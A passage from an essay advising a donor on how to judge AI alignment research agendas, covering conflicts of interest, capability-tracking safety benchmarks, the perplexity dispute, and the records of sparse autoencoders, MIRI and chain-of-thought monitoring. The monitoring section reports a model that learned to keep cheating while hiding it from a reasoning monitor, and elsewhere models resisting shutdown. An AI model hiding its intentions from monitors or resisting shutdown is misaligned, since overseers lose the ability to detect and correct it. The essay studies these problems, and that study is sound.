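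This affects alignment research directly because a few well-known people lead many of its agendas. A funder can remove names from proposals before review, but a reviewer who reads a plan for a non-agentic predictor trained on contextualised statements will probably guess that Bengio is involved. Hiding names helps most with young applicants, because reviewers cannot identify them from their ideas.

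### Publication after the flood

Many donors look at whether someone has published at all. Having written several technical papers was reasonable evidence of ability when each took weeks of skilled work, but AI has changed that. On arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post papers before peer review, monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026. Moderators, who check that papers are suitable for the site but do not referee them, were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

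From 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, a cap that its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). The cap stops only very prolific submitters, so the total can keep growing as more people post one or two papers.

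Now that people can write papers with AI, a list of papers gives a novice weaker evidence of a researcher's skill, even though many papers written with AI are good and some contain important results. Suppose that 80 per cent of competent researchers have posted three papers, compared with 10 per cent of people who lack the skill. Having three papers then gives a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of competence. If AI enables 60 per cent of the unskilled group to post three papers, the ratio falls to 1.3, although the competent researchers' papers are as good as before.

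The reviewers who should filter out the thin papers also use AI. In November 2025 *Nature* reported an analysis of the reviews for ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, by Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. Pangram classed about a fifth of the reviews as entirely AI-generated. Reviewers who all use the same chatbot no longer give an editor independent opinions, even if the AI's reviews are no worse than a person's.

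A donor can partly avoid these problems by ignoring the number of papers and asking the applicant to explain one of them in conversation, with a specialist listening. Someone who did the work should be able to say which experiments failed and why they chose one method over another.

### Screening applicants and ranking agendas

Peer review and credentials are most useful for identifying the weakest work and applicants. Both of the 2014 committees rejected the same 101 papers, and a donor with 200 applications can use similar judgements to remove those from people who show no relevant skill. Some funders then choose by lottery among the remaining applications.

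The screen should test for the skill the project needs. Requiring a doctorate would exclude Yudkowsky, who never went to university but whose ideas shaped several of the agendas. Selecting for eminence in AI would let in people who know little about safety, since most of the experts in Field's survey were unfamiliar with some basic safety concepts. It would be more useful to ask whether anyone on a verified software team has built such software before, or whether other researchers use an interpretability team's tools.

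Both of the donor's original teams would pass a check of credentials and publications. Supporters of provable safety include an MIT professor, and the people who train language models at the big companies have many papers at NeurIPS. Better reviewers would not solve the problem of choosing between them, because reviewers normally compare work of the same kind. An interpretability specialist can tell the donor that one interpretability paper is more careful than another. NIH panels similarly rank cancer proposals against other medical research, but Congress decides how much to spend on cancer and how much on heart disease, by setting separate budgets for the institutes that deal with each. The donor's decision about one million pounds is like the one Congress makes, and high scores from each agenda's own reviewers would not settle it.

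## Studies of money and conflicts of interest

Besides checking experts' credentials and reviews, a novice can ask who gains from each answer. Salaries, shareholdings and grants are often public, and understanding them takes no technical training. Working out how much they distort what an expert says is harder. The best measurements come from medicine, where researchers can compare large numbers of studies with different sponsors.

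### Who pays for drug studies

Goldman's evidence about company-funded drug research came from Mark Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who looked at 44 studies of whether new cancer drugs were worth their cost. Nine of the 24 studies with non-profit sponsors (38 per cent) reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with one of the 20 with company sponsors (5 per cent).

A gap that size would make a company's favourable findings almost worthless as evidence. Suppose the non-profit studies were right that 38 drugs in every 100 are poor value, and companies studied the same mix of drugs. Company studies would then report poor value for five of the 38, but not for the other 33 or the 62 good ones. Learning that a company study had not reported poor value should raise a reader's confidence that the drug was good value only from 62 per cent to 65 per cent (62 out of 95). But companies may pay mainly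 for studies of drugs they expect to do well, in which case more of their favourable conclusions are true and this calculation understates how informative they are.

Larger reviews have found a smaller effect in the same direction. A 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that pools the results of medical studies, found that company-funded studies were 27 per cent more likely than others to report that the product worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion, according to The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research*. It found no apparent difference in how studies reported harms. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) quotes Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, calling it "definitive evidence" of bias.

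The review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) concluded that standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, could not explain the difference. A reader who applied those checks to each study would therefore have missed much of the problem.

This pattern can arise without anyone faking data, because a sponsor can influence which questions researchers ask. *Industry-sponsored economic studies in oncology vs studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations* (Hartmann, Knoth and colleagues, 2003) examined 150 cost studies of cancer care. The type of sponsor was related to the type of economic analysis the researchers chose, but not to whether they tested how much their results depended on their assumptions. An AI company could similarly fund honest, careful work on making chatbots refuse dangerous requests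 but never fund research on whether it should train its next model.

Researchers can also choose a weak comparison. A new drug looks better against a placebo, or a low dose of a competing drug, than against the best existing treatment. Similarly, an alignment team can compare its safety training with no safety training, even though a donor needs to know whether it works better than the method companies already use.

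Another possibility is selective publication. *Rethinking the Threats to Scientific Balance in Contexts of Litigation and Regulation* describes withholding unfavourable evidence from the public as one of the most commonly noted problems in research on corporate influence. If a tool for finding hidden goals is useless, but each test of it has a 5 per cent chance of looking like a success, a team that runs 20 tests has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one publishable success by chance. A reader who sees only the published test cannot tell it from a real discovery.

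Finally, authors can describe a disappointing result in encouraging words. Lundh and colleagues found that results and conclusions agreed less often in company-funded studies, although only six papers had measured this. A grant officer can guard against such wording by having a statistician read the results and write a conclusion before reading the authors' conclusion.

### Interests in alignment research

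Alignment researchers have several kinds of interest, and these pull in different directions.

| Who | What they could gain or lose | What they have a reason to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at AI companies | Salary and shares | Training and monitoring can make products safe enough to sell |
| Outside evaluators | Access to companies' models | Testing works and companies are cooperating |
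| Researchers on charitable grants | The next grant from one of a few foundations | Those foundations are right about the danger |
| Specialists in one method | Skills and a reputation built over years | The method will matter |
| Campaigners and authors | Donations, readers and influence | The danger is great and near |
| Founders of rival AI companies | Investment | Today's language models are a dead end |

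Many people belong in more than one row. The interest in access is easy to overlook because no money changes hands, but an evaluator that offends a company may not be given access again. METR assessed whether Anthropic's progress was speeding up and concluded that it was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) objects that the public got this conclusion without the evidence. When the evidence is secret, outsiders cannot check whether an evaluator's interest in access has softened its report.

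People who warn about AI can also benefit from their warnings. A campaign group that raises the alarm attracts donations, and a company that calls its product dangerously powerful also advertises it. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each called for shared rules or standards for the most advanced AI. Critics quoted in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) argue that such moves are partly designed to protect the leading companies from smaller rivals. Political spending can make a company's motives harder to judge. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has publicly supported limits on superintelligence, but Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) names him as the biggest donor to Leading the Future, which lobbies for policies the AI industry likes.

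Showing that these interests exist is much easier than measuring their effects. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) found that, among AI faculty at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from big technology companies. This finding doesn't show whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. Medical researchers could measure that kind of change because many teams with different sponsors had tested similar drugs, but few alignment questions have answers from even two teams with different funders.

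### Safety scores that rise with ability

There is better evidence on benchmarks, the standard tests whose scores companies publish as signs of safety. If a score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a company can train the bigger model it wanted anyway and present the higher score as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this could happen.

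The researchers calculated a single ability score for each chat model from 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' results on those tests. They then ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked ability.

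Two of the benchmarks measured alignment with human preferences. Scores on MT-Bench, in which an AI judge grades conversations, had a correlation of 0.79 with ability. The correlation was 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public vote for the better of two answers. Tests of ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the two alignment benchmarks looked like further tests of ability. If the team that wants models to follow instructions better reports a higher score on such a benchmark, a donor therefore has only weak evidence that the team's method had any effect.

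A property can be important even if its benchmark has a high correlation. A model that misunderstands fewer requests, for example, is probably safer in that respect. But a high correlation does suggest that companies will improve the property without charitable funding. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a meaningless test would have one too. Nine of the 12 authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit with its own opinions about which safety research is worthwhile, but they published their code, so sceptics can rerun the analysis.

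Later work has found other ways a safety score can mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. The headline score combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records the model catches. Since 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.527 on the first measure and 1 on the second, for a combined score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested on R-Judge scored lower, although all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones.

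The benchmarks also ranked the same models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge it recognised only 4 per cent of the safe records as safe, the worst result of the 18. AgentHarm gives no separate credit for refusing, so a weak model can look safe partly because it fails at the task. A company with four such results could publish only the most flattering one without saying anything false.

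Averaging the benchmarks does not solve the problem. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that eight safety benchmarks did not measure one common property, and that a model can raise its average score by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests labeled as measuring the same ability ranked models in similar orders, while tests labeled as measuring the same safety property often did not. This may be because labels such as "bias" and "refusal" each cover several different things, not because the tests were badly built.

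The companies may not rely on these scores. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), people who had developed safety benchmarks and worked in industry described the evaluations behind their companies' important decisions, and these did not include published benchmarks. A novice who compares companies by published scores may therefore be using evidence that insiders don't use. Scores would be more informative if a team named its tests in advance, reported all of them, and estimated how much each score would have risen in a more capable model without the team's work.

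### The perplexity dispute

Companies also have a stake in how governments and other companies measure AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. A model that always gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. If the probability is one quarter, the perplexity is 4, so lower is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss.

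Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity "and other measurements". They would not cross it until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI, for example by developing a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning. This would affect research agendas, because companies' progress would depend on monitoring research. A week later Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

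Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quickly pointed out that the measure could favour OpenAI because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of one in 16. The first treats the word as one token, so its perplexity is 16. The second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one quarter, so its perplexity is 4. The models predict equally well, but the second would look much closer to a limit. OpenAI staff answered that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference in tokens would be easy.

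Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss was a poor basis for a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes the main evidence, which combined OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability.

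| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models had almost the same loss, and most of the improvement came from later trial-and-error training. A limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan warned that such a limit would push companies towards more of this later training, which may be less safe. Faisal reports that Kaplan would add a capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and that he would have outside auditors work inside the companies to check the numbers.

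Either position is easy to explain by self-interest. OpenAI made most of its progress between 2023 and late 2025 through later training, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), and a limit on loss would not restrict that method. But OpenAI's loss has recently fallen fast, so a limit might stop OpenAI first. Anthropic might object because it would reach the limit sooner, or because it prefers an index it calculates itself. To know which explanation is right, a novice would need to know how each company's unreleased models perform and what it plans to build, and the companies keep most of that secret.

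Motives matter less for claims that other people can check. Anthropic's rival had already published the losses in the table, so Anthropic did not choose them, though it did calculate the capability scores. People outside both companies had already made Kaplan's main point. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment under Davidmanheim's post on the day of OpenAI's proposal, asked whether it would permit unlimited later training, and Don't Worry About the Vase wrote on 30 November that perplexity misses "at least half the picture". Stein-Perlman favors limiting computing power instead, which gave this critic a stake in the argument too, if not a financial one.

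A policymaker can therefore be fairly confident that a limit based on loss alone would be a bad one, whatever Anthropic's motives. OpenAI had mentioned "other measurements", so the companies may not disagree about that. Outsiders would find it much harder to judge how dangerous a model at the proposed limit would be.

### If every insider has a stake

The obvious objection to distrusting experts who have a stake in the outcome is that nobody else knows the systems. In the perplexity dispute, for example, outsiders would not have had the losses without the companies' own scientists. Disinterested experts are also hard to find, since, as Guerrero points out, nearly every expert wants something from the listener. And the heads of AI companies forecast progress better than most, despite their obvious motive to exaggerate. A donor who ignored everyone with a stake would lose some of the best evidence.

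Readers can discount an expert's opinion for a financial interest and still learn from it. Suppose an independent researcher would call a monitoring tool reliable 80 per cent of the time if it is and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't. Approval then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the tool, and disapproval has a ratio of 4 against it. A researcher whose shares depend on the tool might approve 95 per cent of the time if it is reliable and 60 per cent of the time if it isn't. This researcher's approval is weaker evidence than the independent researcher's, with a ratio of only about 1.6, but their disapproval is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 40 to 5, or 8.

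Statements against interest therefore deserve attention, and several appeared in 2026. Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

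Some of these statements required more sacrifice than others. Coxon gave up a job. Pachocki asked for a restraint that would also bind OpenAI's competitors, which could even help OpenAI if the critics of safety rules are right. Publishing the losses was more obviously a sacrifice because, as Pachocki admitted, it gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". The novice has to know what would benefit a speaker before treating a statement as one against the speaker's interest.

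Even a statement against the speaker's own interests may be about the wrong question. Coxon's resignation is evidence about how AI companies behave, but a donor who fully believes it still doesn't know whether to fund proofs, interpretability or better training. The donor would learn more from narrower admissions, such as an interpretability researcher reporting that a tool missed most of the hidden goals in a test, or a company's safety team saying that its own training method stopped working on a larger model.

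### Disclosure and replication

Medical journals have long asked authors to declare who paid for their work. This lets readers discount the findings, but they may not discount them enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when they kept it secret, and the people they advised did not fully correct for it. Valuing coins is much simpler than judging alignment research, but someone who cannot judge a technical claim has even less idea how large the correction should be.

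A funding declaration is more useful when it includes what the sponsor was allowed to do. "Supported by an AI company" might mean that the company gave an unconditional gift, or that it chose the research question, supplied the model and could veto publication. The second arrangement would allow the distortions that researchers have found in drug studies.

Replication by people with a different interest is better, because it tests the claim and readers don't have to guess at the motive. Wang and colleagues, who gave their affiliations as independent researchers, reran the benchmarks with the official code. They also reported that one of their own early findings disappeared as they added models. With seven models, doing well on AgentHarm seemed to go with doing badly at recognising safe records, with a correlation of −0.64. A team that needed a striking result could have stopped there, but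 they continued to 18 models and the correlation was 0.02.

Outsiders can replicate a result only when they can use the models. Many of the results that matter most to alignment concern unreleased systems, so replicating them depends on the company's permission. Auditors of the kind Kaplan proposes would help, but if the company chooses and pays them, they have an interest too. For research on public models, the obstacle is mostly money. A donor could set aside £50,000 of the million to pay a team from a rival agenda to repeat the most important experiment, and announce this before making the grant.

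### Asking an AI model

Many people now take hard questions to a chatbot, which can process both teams' papers in minutes. But a novice who asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini which alignment agenda to fund is consulting the product of a company with a stake in the answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models that depend on training methods, and would lose from a general halt in AI development. The answer could be biased even if nobody at the company planned it, because staff choose the examples, written principles and ratings that shape the model, and their assumptions could carry over into it.

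A novice can partly test whether this happens on a particular question. One way is to describe the perplexity dispute with the two companies' names swapped and see whether the model changes sides. If it does, its opinion depends on more than the arguments. If it doesn't, it may still have recognised the dispute, or it may favour something both companies believe.

Asking models from several companies helps when the companies' interests conflict, as in that dispute. It helps much less in judging whether better training can make AI safe, because every company that sells a chatbot would like the answer to be yes. A model can still help a novice who asks for things other people can check, such as the strongest published objection to each proposal, the experiments that failed, and who paid for them.

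## What research agendas promised and what they delivered

A donor funds a line of research, and its track record, including its failed experiments, can be much better or worse than the records of the people who work on it. Goldman wanted novices to check the past claims of individual experts, but Yudkowsky's forecasts about the speed of AI, for instance, are weak evidence of whether his institute's mathematics was good. Researchers also move between agendas, while the promises they made for the old one stay online.

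### Lakatos's test

The philosopher Imre Lakatos developed a way to judge such records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that he judged whole research programmes, not single theories. Researchers in a programme share a "hard core" of ideas that they refuse to give up, and when a prediction fails they change some other assumption. For example, an astronomer who sees a planet stray from its predicted path will look for an undiscovered planet before doubting Newton's law of gravity. Lakatos thought this was reasonable because every programme has unexplained results at every stage, so a failed prediction is not enough to condemn one.

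A research programme is progressive if it leads researchers to predictions that nobody else was making, and some of these come true. It is degenerating if they make no new predictions, or only false ones, and mostly explain failures afterwards. *Science and Pseudoscience*, LSE's transcript of a 1973 radio talk, contains Lakatos's favourite example. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when and where a comet would reappear, and it came back on schedule decades later, after both men had died. Marxists, by contrast, predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society, and devised an explanation after it happened in Russia instead.

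Lakatos gave theories no credit for predicting what everyone already expected. He later accepted that a known fact can count in a theory's favor if the theory wasn't designed to explain it, as when Einstein's theory accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers for decades. This rule excludes much of what people say about AI incidents. After the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, supporters of several agendas could all explain it, so none of the agendas should get credit for the explanation.

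To apply the test, a novice needs a dated promise, a stated criterion for success and a later report of what happened. Finding these takes patience more than technical skill. The criterion is usually the hardest to find, because researchers often announce a hope without saying what would fulfil it. It helps to start with the promise and then look for the outcome, because someone who starts with published successes will miss the projects that quietly ended. Alignment researchers promise tools as well as discoveries, so it also helps to ask whether a tool works better than the simplest alternative.

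### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers want to understand these numbers, but a single number usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild the activations from a large set of "features", using only a few at a time. They hope that each feature will match one concept a person can recognise, such as an insult or a line of code.

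In October 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* reported success on a small model and suggested that the next main obstacle to interpreting large ones was "engineering rather than science". The company hoped that this would eventually let people monitor and steer models from the inside. In a progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling up sparse autoencoders as one of its two main goals. In 2024, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, called sparse autoencoders an effective technique and presented a better design. The new design rebuilt activations more accurately from a given number of features, but this did not establish whether anyone could do anything useful with those features.

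Seven of the eight people who wrote that paper then helped to test this. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day help with hard tasks, such as catching a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible. The team chose a task that people outside interpretability cared about, detecting when a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. They compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that is trained on labelled examples and uses all the activations at once. They expected sparse autoencoders to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

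The researchers trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text meant to trick the model into complying. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text for an innocent purpose, such as counting its words. The final test used 3,850 prompts, with jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training data. The linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and new prompts. A detector that used one feature could not fit the training examples, and one that used about 20 did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones.

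Smith and colleagues then looked for an explanation that didn't count against the method, as Lakatos would expect. Their autoencoders had learned from ordinary text, so they might have missed features that matter in conversations. Training on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders did help the team find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe too.

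The team stopped treating sparse autoencoders as a priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It based this on both this experiment and other researchers' disappointing results when using the method to steer models or remove knowledge from them. The team argued that good uses should be easier to find if the method were a big advance. Smith and colleagues also doubted whether a model contains one set of "true concepts" for an autoencoder to discover. That is a scientific question, so Anthropic's feeling that engineering was the main obstacle now looks premature.

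*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at spotting flaws in datasets. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they were "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared once they found a strong method to compare against. Novices should therefore give little weight to the first good result from a new tool. They should also not treat this paper and the Google DeepMind report as independent evidence, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, worked on both. The paper's negative result is easier to trust than one from a rival alone, because supporters of sparse autoencoders wrote the paper with Tegmark, who advocates a rival approach, proofs of safety.

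Researchers at Anthropic continued this work, using a newer tool related to the sparse autoencoder. Fortune (2025) reported in March of that year that they had found that when Claude writes a rhyming poem, it chooses the rhyming words in advance and works backwards to build the lines. Few people would have expected this of a system trained to predict the next word. Lakatos valued surprises of this sort, although the researchers found this one by observation and had not deduced it from a theory.

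Google DeepMind and Anthropic defined success somewhat differently. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* complains that interpretability researchers do the extra work of understanding a model and then have to compete on scores with methods that skip it, so work survives because it scores well rather than because it explains anything. This objection has some force, because a linear probe detects only what somebody thought to label, while understanding the model might reveal a danger nobody had imagined. Smith and colleagues themselves still expected sparse autoencoders to help investigate mysterious failures. But claims of understanding need a test too, or the programme can never fail. In keeping with their own aim, the ambitious researchers could use their account of a model to predict its behaviour in a situation nobody has tried, publish the prediction, and then run the model.

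Google DeepMind's team lowered its aims. Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised the new hope as picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time and filling the gaps with other techniques. The team said openly that it had changed course, which matters because lowering a target can hide a failure. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* commits the team to measuring progress on concrete tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported the change by citing an Anthropic study of whether Claude knows it is being tested, in which a simple way of adjusting activations worked better than complex methods.

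Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered 9 per cent of those features. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but the result fits the doubts of the previous year. The 2023 promise has a poor record by Lakatos's standard. The wider project of reading models' internals has a better record because it includes linear probes, which worked.

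### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000, spent years on the mathematical theory now called agent foundations. In MIRI's 2014 technical agenda, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein argued that researchers would not know how to build a safe general AI even with unlimited computing power. They compared the problem to chess, for which Claude Shannon described a procedure in 1950 that would play perfectly on an unlimited computer, 47 years before a real computer beat the world champion. They wanted idealised solutions of this kind for alignment. Their open problems included how a system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove, and how to design a system that lets people correct it or switch it off.

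Lakatos had a version of his test for theories like this one, which don't make predictions about things like comets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he developed it to criticise the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had set out to show how facts can partly confirm a scientific theory. Each attempt raised smaller problems, and solving those raised even smaller ones. The programme looked busy but ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos called this a degenerating problem-shift, in which researchers end up solving only problems they created themselves. He did not object to changing problems if the new one was more important.

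MIRI's record is mixed by this standard. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues gave a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. If the probabilities were prices in a betting market, no bettor with an efficient strategy and a limited amount to lose could make unlimited profits. This answered much of a question on the original list, but the method is far too slow for practical use. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues examined several designs for switching systems off and found that none met all their requirements.

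At the end of 2020 the institute announced that another line of research, which it had begun in 2017 and mostly kept private, had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said that policy and public communication would come first. The institute's leaders thought alignment research had moved too slowly, and AI too fast, for anyone to finish in time. The public reaction to ChatGPT had also made them more hopeful about persuading governments to act. The remaining agent foundations researchers left that year to continue their work independently.

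MIRI's leaders did not say the mathematics was wrong, so a donor who expects superintelligence much later than they do could accept their account and still fund the theory. A donor who shares their forecast has little reason to, because the theory would not be finished in time.

The researcher John Wentworth defended the aim of this work in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), arguing that most measures of good behaviour break down when a powerful system tries hard to score well on them. Theorists should therefore look for definitions that still hold under those conditions. Wentworth's example is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If it is zero, no system, however clever, can learn anything about one from the other. Wentworth's argument is a good reason to want such definitions, but it does not show that MIRI found one for "agent" or "goal".

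Defenders also credit MIRI with foresight. Years before any AI system resisted being switched off, its researchers were writing about the possibility, and some models trained on narrow antisocial tasks now resist. MIRI deserves some credit for this in Lakatos's sense. But its researchers had reasoned about systems that pursue a fixed goal, and today's models may resist for other reasons, such as imitating people in their training text. Also, because the prediction is about the danger, it gives a donor who is impressed by it a reason to take the danger seriously, but not much reason to think that MIRI's theory will remove it.

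### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In another agenda, researchers have people or a second AI read this text for signs that the model plans to cheat or deceive. Arb Research notes that the approach depends on the text accurately reflecting how the model reached its answer, and on training not teaching the model to disguise its reasoning.

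In July 2025 more than 40 researchers, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose subtitle calls the method a "new and fragile opportunity". They described several ways it could stop working, including companies building models that reason without words or training models in ways that make the text less readable. They asked companies to measure how much the written reasoning reveals and to consider this when deciding how to build new models.

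They already had evidence of the danger. Earlier that year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had trained a model on programming tasks and used a second model to read its reasoning. The second model caught a lot of cheating, because the first often wrote that it was going to cheat. When the researchers penalised the first model for writing this, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

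The method has since become less dependable. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

This case is hard to judge by Lakatos's test. The researchers warned that the opportunity to monitor models by reading their written reasoning might not last, and it is shrinking, which suggests they understood what they were working on. But a donor also wants the method to work, and a correct warning that a tool will fail is no reason to fund more work on it. The warning also wasn't very risky, because the paper gave no date or probability, so another ten years of informative written reasoning would not have contradicted it. A more precise warning would have predicted what share of planned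 cheating a reader would catch in the following year's models.

Reading a 2025 model's written reasoning was worth funding if it prevented an accident that year, even if the method fails on later models. The paper promised roughly this much. A donor considering the agenda now could fund ways to detect when the written reasoning stops being informative, but should doubt any plan that needs it to remain informative in systems far more capable than people.

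### When researchers give up their own agenda

Google DeepMind's team and MIRI both turned away from work they had pursued for years. Bennington (2020), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, argues that a change of mind like this should influence a novice when evidence is the best explanation for it. The novice should check that the expert still shares the field's standards of evidence, appears to have responded to evidence, has no bias that would explain the change better, and goes on to make successful new predictions.

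Bennington's good example is Georg Rheticus, a mathematician whose teacher believed that the sun goes round the earth. Rheticus travelled to Poland in 1539 to find out whether Copernicus's theory was plausible, accepted it within four months, and wrote to his teacher explaining why in painstaking detail. The bad example is C. C. Little, an American scientist who wrote in 1944 that it was unwise to fill the lungs repeatedly with tobacco smoke, and who later became the first scientific director of the tobacco industry's research committee. When asked in 1960 whether it was still unwise, he answered, "No, as a general answer." He also argued in court that the existence of smokers without cancer proved smoking and cancer were not connected, though other scientists did not use the word "cause" in that sense.

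Google DeepMind's researchers published an experiment in which a linear probe beat sparse autoencoders. They had spent years becoming experts in sparse autoencoders, so they had something to lose by publishing this, which makes the finding more credible. They also reported a result that favoured sparse autoencoders and admitted that the comparison was slightly unfair. An employer that sells AI models may well prefer useful tools to pure understanding, but that does not explain why the linear probe won.

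A team's decision to abandon its own method can be stronger evidence against the method than a critic's opinion. Suppose a team that has invested years in a method would abandon it 40 per cent of the time if the method was going to fail and 10 per cent of the time if it was going to succeed. The team's departure then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of failure. If a rival would dismiss the method 90 per cent of the time if it was going to fail and 70 per cent of the time otherwise, the rival's dismissal has a ratio of only about 1.3.

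Bennington considers the objection that experts who change their minds admit an earlier mistake, and so look less reliable than someone who was right all along. He replies that strong evidence for the new view can outweigh this. For a donor, the 2025 report is a good reason to put less money into sparse autoencoders. It is also a small reason to doubt the team's judgement about which agenda to pursue next, and to look for researchers who doubted the method in 2023 and gave the right reasons.

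MIRI's change is harder to interpret. The institute's leaders stopped expecting to finish the theory in time, more because of a forecast about AI than because of anything they discovered in the mathematics. They also judge such questions largely by argument, while most machine-learning researchers want experiments, so a novice cannot easily tell whether they share the field's standards of evidence. Their turn to policy is still a bad sign for the theory, since few people had more reason to believe in it. But it is not evidence for any rival agenda, because they did not move to one.

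Donors can also misjudge how often researchers change their minds, because a team that gives up a famous method attracts more attention than a student who takes it up. Before treating a departure as part of a trend, a donor should ask how many researchers have recently taken up the method.

### Programmes that recover

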